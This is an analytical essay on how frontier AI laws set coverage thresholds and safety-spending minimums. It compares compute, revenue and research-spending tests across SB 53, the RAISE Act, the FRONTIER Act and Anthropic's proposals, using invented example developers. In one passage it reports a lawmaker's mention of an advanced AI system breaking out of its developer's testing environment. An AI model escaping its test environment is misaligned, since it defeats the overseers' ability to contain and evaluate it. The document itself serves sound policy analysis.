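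Bunching among AI models would be hard to detect even if it were common. Suppose developers release 60 models a year between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Only about two of them would normally fall between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^26. Chance alone would leave that range empty about one year in eleven, so a one-year gap would be weak evidence of bunching. Outside estimates of a model's compute can also be wrong by more than 20 percent, so nobody relying on them could say with confidence which side of the threshold a nearby model was on.

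No known model had passed the 10^26 FLOP threshold in Biden's order by the end of 2024, while the order was in force, probably because developers hadn't yet scaled that far rather than because they were avoiding it. GPT-4 had used only about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Reporting also costs little, so developers had little reason to stay below the threshold. At least 20 models exceeded the EU's threshold, some of them after the law's text was public, which suggests that such duties don't deter leading developers. A $20 million minimum on safety spending would give smaller developers a much stronger reason to stay below a threshold.

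### Fine-tuning and split training runs

A developer can train a stronger model and still stay below a compute threshold if some of the training isn't counted. For example, it could pretrain a model with 0.95 × 10^26 FLOP and then fine-tune it. Pistillo and Villalobos found it unclear whether Biden's order counted fine-tuning. They recommend counting it once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute, because they found that general performance improved measurably, by about 2 percent, at roughly that point. But under that rule, a developer could fine-tune the model above with 14 percent more compute, reach a total of 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP, and remain exempt.

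Counting every operation would close that gap, but it raises Sacks's concern about start-ups that fine-tune someone else's large model. Such a start-up might spend $50,000, which at $56 million for 10^26 FLOP buys about 9 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the threshold. If the law also counted the original model's compute, the start-up would exceed the threshold before it did any training. SB 1047 treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. A sensible rule would count all of a company's own training toward its total but leave out the compute another company used to train the original model.

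Splitting is harder to prevent. Instead of training one model with 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, a developer could train three with 0.9 × 10^26 each, perhaps one for programming, one for science and one for everything else, and send each question to the most suitable one. The three would probably be worse than a single large model, since each has to learn the same basics. But developers can merge models after training. Ball describes work by the Japanese company Sakana AI in which merging two models took very little additional compute and produced a model that did better on tests than either of them.

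A law could add up the compute of the models that a developer offers as one product. It shouldn't add up everything a developer trains, because a company with 30 small, harmless models of 4 × 10^24 FLOP each would then be above 10^26 FLOP. Enforcing such a rule would depend on finding the separate training runs. A developer could spread its training across several cloud companies, subsidiaries or countries, and auditors at the second level described by Brundage and colleagues can't detect runs that a company hides.

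Some researchers have suggested that regulators watch for large training runs somewhat below the threshold, as banks watch for customers who split a deposit to avoid a reporting limit. That would catch the most obvious cases of avoidance. It would also require reports from developers the threshold was meant to exempt, though a short report costs far less than meeting a spending minimum.

### Burdens above the line

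Even with a perfectly placed threshold, a fixed minimum would take a larger share of some covered developers' budgets than of others', and those shares would shrink as budgets grew. In 2026, $20 million would be about 6 percent of the budget of the smallest developer above 10^26 FLOP, but at most 0.17 percent of Anthropic's.

The threshold also works against the minimum by exempting smaller developers, the only ones the minimum would require to spend more. If developers spend 5 percent of their budgets on safety, the $20 million minimum requires extra spending only from those with budgets below $400 million. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP exempts those with budgets below about $320 million, so the minimum affects only developers between those two figures. Raising the threshold to 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP would exempt them too. By 2028, cheaper compute would lower the budget exempted at 10^26 FLOP to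 about $140 million. The minimum would then affect more developers, but the additional ones would all be smaller developers that the threshold had originally exempted.

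## Do revenue tests, spending tests and tiers work better?

A compute threshold spares small developers better when it is combined with a test of revenue or research spending. If a $20 million minimum applied only to developers that spend at least $1 billion a year on research, it would never exceed 2 percent of a developer's research budget. But such a minimum would rarely make anyone spend more on safety, and a small company with a dangerous model would still be exempt.

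### The tests in current laws and bills

California's SB 53 sorts frontier AI developers into two tiers by revenue. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents, but only a large one must publish a safety framework.

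New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two tests. The governor signed its final amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois' SB 315 also applies a revenue test only to large developers and requires them to have independent audits, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That bill was awaiting the governor's signature in June. By August, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* counted three states with laws of this kind.

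The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has three levels. Any developer that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP falls in the lowest, whatever its revenue or budget. Each higher level adds a minimum revenue and minimum AI development spending, both totaled over the preceding 36 months. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it becomes law first.

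Anthropic's June 2026 framework is the only one of these proposals that treats its company tests as alternatives. Quartz reports that it would apply to models above 10^25 FLOP if the developer either earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Baker Botts says Anthropic's later draft bill puts the framework's ideas into legal form, but gives the company tests only for the framework.

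| Law or proposal | Training compute | Company test | How the tests combine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, large developers | Over 10^26 FLOP | Annual revenue over $500 million | Compute and revenue | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, large developers | Over 10^26 FLOP | Annual revenue over $500 million | Compute and revenue | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
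| Illinois SB 315, large developers | Over 10^26 FLOP | A revenue test | Compute and revenue | Enacted in 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, lowest level | Over 10^26 FLOP | None | Compute alone | Bill not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $50 million revenue, at least $1 billion AI spending, in 36 months | Compute and revenue and spending | Bill not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $5 billion revenue, at least $10 billion AI spending, in 36 months | Compute and revenue and spending | Bill not enacted |
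| Anthropic's framework | Over 10^25 FLOP | Over $500 million AI revenue, or over $1 billion AI research | Compute and either revenue or research | Published proposal |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Over 10^25 FLOP | Presumably the framework's | Presumably as in the framework | Draft, not introduced |

If the draft bill keeps the framework's company tests, Sacks's warning that it would "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" looks exaggerated, because very few start-ups earn $500 million from AI or spend $1 billion on research.

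The figures look similar but cover different periods and kinds of revenue. The FRONTIER Act's $1 billion is a three-year total, so a developer reaches it by spending about $333 million a year, a third of the annual spending threshold in Anthropic's framework. California and New York count all of a company's revenue, while the framework counts only revenue from AI. A supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales would be a large developer in California if it trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The framework would not cover it unless it also earned a lot from AI or spent heavily on AI research.

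The tests also differ in timing. A company that earned $100 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not count as a large developer in California until January 2028. Under the FRONTIER Act, the totals would be checked at the start of every month. Once the law had been in place for a year, a new large developer would have 90 days to publish its framework.

The bill lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them. It also requires the department to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which would normally be a reason to lower a compute threshold. California has no such restriction. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, although the legislature would have to adopt them.

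### The argument for revenue

Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that opposed SB 1047, wants coverage thresholds to be based on revenue. Its paper *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025) argues that a competitive model is expensive for anyone to build, so neither training cost nor compute separates start-ups from large companies. It also argues that a company with high revenue has already succeeded in the market and can pay for lawyers and auditors. The firm invests in start-ups, which would benefit from this rule.

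Appenzeller and Perault also point out that a model's cost is hard to define. If one company spends $10 million fine-tuning a model that another spent $40 million to pretrain, the result cost either $10 million or $50 million, depending on what the law counts. Their most extreme example is a model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on examples of reasoning. They estimate that the final training run cost less than $1,000, but that all the research behind the model at both companies cost close to $1 billion.

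That is a good argument against a threshold for the cost of a single model. It doesn't apply to a threshold for a company's total yearly spending on AI research, because nobody has to divide that total among models.

They estimate that as much as 90 percent of the cost of developing a model comes before the final run, and conclude that even a $100 million training-cost threshold could cover start-ups. That conclusion holds only if the law counts the cost of all the earlier work. If it counted only the final run, a developer that reached $100 million could have spent up to $1 billion in total, and would probably not be considered a small company.

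A revenue test also requires choosing a threshold. Appenzeller and Perault accept that a low one would cover start-ups, and they criticize a Colorado proposal that set it at $5 million. They are more favorable to a Texas proposal that set it at $100 billion, which would have exempted Anthropic, whose revenue was roughly $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. In California, legislators raised SB 53's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped its audits to reduce opposition, according to the California State Assembly's *SB 53*.

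### A rich lab with nothing to sell

The main objection to a revenue test is that a developer can have billions of dollars from investors and no customers. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion in 2025, before it had sold a product. A company like that can afford lawyers and auditors as easily as one with sales.

Thieves can steal an unreleased model, and its developer can lose control of it. Revenue tests are therefore only partly justified by the fact that a model without customers has nobody to misuse it. In *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from Lori Trahan's office, Representative Erin Houchin mentions an advanced AI system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment. ARI wants its rules to cover models that a developer uses only internally, because these can become dangerous before the public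 has access to them.

An earlier draft of the federal FRONTIER Act covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, so a lab with no sales would have had no obligations. The bill has since dropped that condition from its lowest tier but kept revenue conditions for the two higher tiers. Under the bill, a lab with no revenue has to report on its models and incidents, but however much it spends, it doesn't have to publish a safety framework or pay for an audit.

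### The argument for research spending

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, suggests a test that would cover such a lab. Frontier AI rules would apply to any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Ball had called compute thresholds ineffective in 2024.

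One of their reasons is that compute has become a worse guide to ability. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, beat many frontier models at programming and mathematics, though OpenAI almost certainly trained it with less than 10^26 FLOP. Compute is also getting harder to define. A law would have to specify whether to count the compute a developer uses to generate training data or to repeat part of a failed run. If models keep learning while customers use them, it would also have to specify how much of that counts as training.

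Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some dangers come from the company rather than from any one model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful new training method, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, none of them above the compute threshold. A rule that covers the whole company can deal with all of these.

For a spending minimum, the biggest advantage of a test based on research spending is that it caps the relative burden. If the required amount is *F* and the law covers only developers with research budgets of at least *S*, the requirement is at most *F*/*S* of any covered developer's research budget. With *F* at $20 million and *S* at $1 billion, the cap is 2 percent, however cheap chips become. A compute threshold sets no such cap, because the smallest budget that can reach it falls every year.

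They expect a spending threshold to need updating less often than a compute threshold, which may be optimistic. If a developer's research budget grew 3.5-fold a year, in line with training costs, it would go from $100 million to $1 billion in less than two years. At 77 percent growth, it would take four years. Anthropic's total costs went from $592 million in 2023 to $3.37 billion in 2024, so it might have crossed the threshold that year. An outdated spending threshold would still do less harm than an outdated compute threshold, because every developer above it could afford the minimum.

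### Staying under a spending threshold

A developer could try to avoid the test by splitting its research among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already treat related companies as one in bankruptcy, labor and banking law. They add that an attempt would be obvious because there are so few frontier developers.

California's SB 53 adds together companies that control one another "directly or indirectly", but the FRONTIER Act defines an affiliate as one that controls, or is controlled by, another company "through an intermediary". Read literally, that definition leaves out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. A court might well reject that reading, but Congress could remove the doubt by copying SB 53's wording.

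A developer could also relabel research costs as customer service costs, as it could to lower a percentage floor. The FRONTIER Act prevents a different trick, spreading costs over several years in the accounts, by counting development spending when the developer pays or incurs it. A developer that buys $1 billion of chips for training therefore counts the full amount at once.

The bill counts spending on security and evaluation toward the same total, so safety work can push a developer over the threshold. Suppose a developer has spent $990 million in three years and meets the other conditions. If it spends another $10 million on safety tests, it counts as a large developer and takes on the extra duties. Excluding safety spending from the total would solve this, but developers could then stay under the threshold by relabeling ordinary research as safety.

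Revenue is easier to check. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that outsiders can verify and that let a company know early whether the law will cover it. A test based on what a company "plans to spend" does badly on both criteria. Last year's revenue does better because it can be verified from the company's accounts and customers' payments, and the figure is settled before the new year's training begins.

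### Five developers under three tests

The following example applies the $20 million minimum to five invented developers.

- A is a giant with a $20 billion research budget, billions in revenue and a model far above 10^26 FLOP.
- B has $300 million in revenue, a $1.5 billion research budget and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP.
- C has no revenue, a $2 billion research budget and a 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP model.
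- D has no revenue, a $150 million research budget and a 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP model.
- E is a small firm with a $40 million budget. It made a very capable model with only 10^24 FLOP by distilling a stronger one.

| Developer | Share of research budget that $20 million takes | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP and $500 million revenue | Over 10^26 FLOP and either $500 million revenue or $1 billion research |
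|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| B | 1.3% | Covered | Exempt | Covered |
| C | 1% | Covered | Exempt | Covered |
| D | 13% | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| E | 50% | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

The compute threshold alone is too harsh on D. The revenue test exempts D, but it also exempts B and C, which could easily afford $20 million. The most sensible of the three options is to let either revenue or research spending trigger the duty, and under it nobody pays more than 1.3 percent.

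It also removes nearly all of the minimum's effect. If all five developers already spend 5 percent of their research budgets on safety, A spends $1 billion, B $75 million and C $100 million. Only D, at $7.5 million, and E, at $2 million, fall short of $20 million, and the test exempts both. The minimum would matter only if B or C spent unusually little on safety. At 0.5 percent, for example, B would have to add $12.5 million and C $10 million. This benefit is modest, but careful developers would have no added expense beyond the paperwork.

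D's exemption doesn't depend on how dangerous its model is. D used 80 percent as much compute as C, so their models might be about equally dangerous. A legislature could exempt D from the $20 million requirement and still require cheaper precautions. A basic audit would cost 0.2 to 0.4 percent of D's budget, based on the price Brundage and colleagues estimate.

### The same developers under the actual laws

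Only A counts as large under the California and New York laws. B, C and D must provide only the basic reports, and E has no obligations. B would have counted as large in California if the legislature had kept the original $100 million revenue threshold.

New York's original law would have covered more developers. It counted a newly trained model as a frontier model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*. A large developer was one that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. At $2 a chip-hour, B's training run costs about $110 million, so that run alone would have made B a large developer. C's run costs about $83 million and D's about $67 million, so neither model would have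 counted as a frontier model. The amendment replaced the spending test for large developers with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, so developers like B no longer count as large.

If each company's finances stayed the same for three years, B would be large under the FRONTIER Act, with $900 million in revenue and $4.5 billion in spending. C would have spent $6 billion but would remain at the lowest level with D. C would become large if it started earning a little over $17 million a year, which is less than 1 percent of its research budget. Requiring companies to meet either the revenue test or the spending test, instead of both, would fix this, but the $50 million revenue threshold would then have to rise to avoid covering many companies that spend little on research.

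ARI's blueprint would cover developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It would almost certainly cover A, B and C, and would cover D if D spent two-thirds of its research budget on training.

### The small firm that every test misses

None of these tests covers E. New York's original law came closest because it also covered some distilled models, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman. But the compute for distillation had to cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq. E's training run would cost about $560,000 at $2 a chip-hour, roughly a ninth of that.

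Lowering the compute threshold to 10^24 FLOP would cover E along with many harmless companies, and the $20 million minimum would then take half of E's budget. The EU's approach, which lets a regulator designate a dangerous model below the threshold, is more promising. But the regulator would still have to find out that the model was dangerous, and E has little reason to volunteer that information.

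SB 53 acknowledges this gap in its findings, which state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the same objection to their own proposal. They write that if dangerous abilities spread to many developers, strict limits on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work. They recommend investing in society's defenses, but admit that they have no very good answer.

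### Changing the amount instead of the threshold

A legislature could keep D under the spending rule and ask it for less. The table compares the flat $20 million with three alternatives.

In the tiered version, a developer owes $1 million if its research budget is below $500 million, $20 million if the budget is between $500 million and $5 billion, and $200 million above that. In the phased version, it owes 5 percent of the part of its budget above $100 million, up to $20 million. In the last version, the four developers pay into a research fund in proportion to their research budgets. Their payments total $80 million, the same as if each paid $20 million.

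| Developer | Flat amount | Tiers | Phased amount | Proportional fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20 million (0.1%) | $200 million (1%) | $20 million (0.1%) | $67.7 million (0.34%) |
| B | $20 million (1.3%) | $20 million (1.3%) | $20 million (1.3%) | $5.1 million (0.34%) |
| C | $20 million (1%) | $20 million (1%) | $20 million (1%) | $6.8 million (0.34%) |
| D | $20 million (13%) | $1 million (0.7%) | $2.5 million (1.7%) | $0.5 million (0.34%) |

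Tiers largely fix the unequal burden. They also slow the decline of the minimum's share as a developer grows, because the minimum rises with each tier. Within the middle tier, however, the share still falls from 4 percent at $500 million to 0.4 percent just below $5 billion, and in the top tier it keeps falling toward zero. Even a $200 million minimum would require no new spending from A, which already spends $1 billion on safety in this example.

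Each tier also creates a notch, a sudden jump in required spending. A developer whose budget goes from just under $5 billion to just over it must spend another $180 million on safety. More tiers would make the jumps smaller. If the first tier required $20 million at a budget of $500 million, and both figures doubled at each later tier, the minimum would stay between 2 and 4 percent of the budget.

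That is almost a percentage floor, but it is easier to verify because the auditor only has to know which tier a budget is in. With the original three tiers, a developer with a $7 billion budget gains nothing by hiding $1 billion of it, whereas under a 4 percent floor it would save $40 million. Disputes would arise mainly about budgets close to a threshold.

The FRONTIER Act also uses tiers, but it varies developers' duties instead of the amount they must spend. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, every frontier developer must report on its models and on incidents. Large developers must also have a safety framework, register and undergo an annual audit, and very large ones must do all of this and also retain a licensed verifier for ongoing assessment. This spares small developers the most expensive work, and no one has to decide how much each developer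 should spend. However, the notches remain, and a developer like C still avoids most of the duties.

### Phasing in the duty

A phased amount removes the notch. In the version above, a developer with a $101 million budget owes only $50,000, and every extra dollar of research adds 5 cents to the requirement until the requirement reaches $20 million. As a share of the budget, the requirement peaks at 4 percent, when the budget is $500 million, compared with 20 percent for a developer just above a $100 million threshold under the flat rule.

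Below $500 million, though, the auditor has to know the developer's exact budget, so for the developers it helps, the phased minimum loses the main advantage of a fixed one. Above $500 million, it is an ordinary $20 million minimum, which becomes a smaller share of a developer's budget as that budget grows.

A legislature could instead phase in the duty over time. Suppose a developer crosses the threshold with a $100 million research budget and owes $5 million in the first year, $10 million in the second and $20 million from the third. If its budget grows by 77 percent a year, it owes 5 percent of that budget in the first year, 5.6 percent in the second and 6.4 percent in the third. If its budget doesn't grow, it owes 20 percent by the third year. A phase-in therefore helps a successful start-up much more than a struggling one.

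The FRONTIER Act's 90 days are meant for writing a framework and hiring an auditor. They would do little to help a company that had to find an extra $20 million every year.

### Waiving fees for small firms

American drug regulation offers another model. The Food and Drug Administration charged about $4.3 million in fiscal year 2025 to review a new drug application with clinical data. It can waive the fee for a company's first application if the company has fewer than 500 employees, counting affiliates, and doesn't already have an approved drug on the market. The company must still show that its drug is safe and effective.

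An AI law could do the same by excusing a small developer from paying into a safety fund for its first frontier model while still requiring it to test the model. This would relieve new entrants of much of the burden. But someone else would have to make up the lost money, and the developer would owe the full fee for its second model even if the first had earned nothing.

The number of employees would also be a poor measure of size. An AI lab with a few hundred people can spend billions of dollars on chips, so C might qualify for a waiver. A limit on total research spending would work better.

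New York's law already requires large developers to pay the cost of the office that administers it, "in pro rata shares". The clause doesn't specify how to calculate each share, and the method could greatly change what a smaller developer pays. Suppose the office costs $10 million a year and there are two large developers, one with $600 million in revenue and one with $60 billion. If they split the cost equally, each pays $5 million, which is 0.8 percent of the smaller one's revenue. If they split it in proportion to revenue, the smaller one pays about $99,000.

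Smaller developers pay nothing toward the office. The law also exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York to the extent they do academic research on AI, so a university laboratory would not have to pay even if it trained a model above the threshold.

### Testing at public expense

The government could do some of the safety work itself. In ARI's blueprint, federal staff would test every covered developer's models and inspect its safety practices from the start, because ARI doesn't think enough competent private verifiers exist yet. Accredited private verifiers could take over part of the work later, but the government would always do some examinations.

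Some of this already happens voluntarily. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, but these companies need the help least. California's SB 53 could be more useful to small developers. It set up a consortium to create CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research and safety testing, according to the California State Assembly.

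Public testing is cheap compared with a spending minimum. The earlier study of whether a model helps untrained people make a pathogen cost nearly $1.2 million. Running one such study on each of the 15 or so models a year that are at least a tenth as large as the largest would cost the government about $18 million, less than the minimum for a single developer. The government could also test models from firms like E, which couldn't afford many studies of their own.

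If the government ran the tests, a small developer would no longer have to pay as much for a test as a large one. A legislature could recover the cost by charging each developer in proportion to its research spending. Developers would still have to pay to fix whatever the tests find, and the tests would not make developer A spend more on research. ARI expects that the number of covered developers will grow and that the government probably can't examine all of them continuously by itself, so small developers might have to wait for a test before they could release a model.

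### Paying into a shared fund

A shared fund with proportional payments comes closest to an equal burden. In the example above, all four developers pay 0.34 percent of their research budgets, and D owes $500,000 instead of $20 million. If the law fixes the percentage, the fund grows with the industry. If the law fixes the $80 million total, the payments fall as a share of the industry's budget, just as the flat minimum does.

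The regulator again needs each developer's research budget to calculate the payments. A would have the strongest reason to understate its budget, since it pays 85 percent of the total. Revenue would be easier to check, but B and C would pay little or nothing if payments were based on it.

The fund could pay for research that helps every developer, such as better tests for dangerous abilities, and E could use the results without contributing. But developers might cut their own safety research in response. If A counted its $67.7 million payment as part of the $1 billion it already spends on safety, its total safety spending would not increase.
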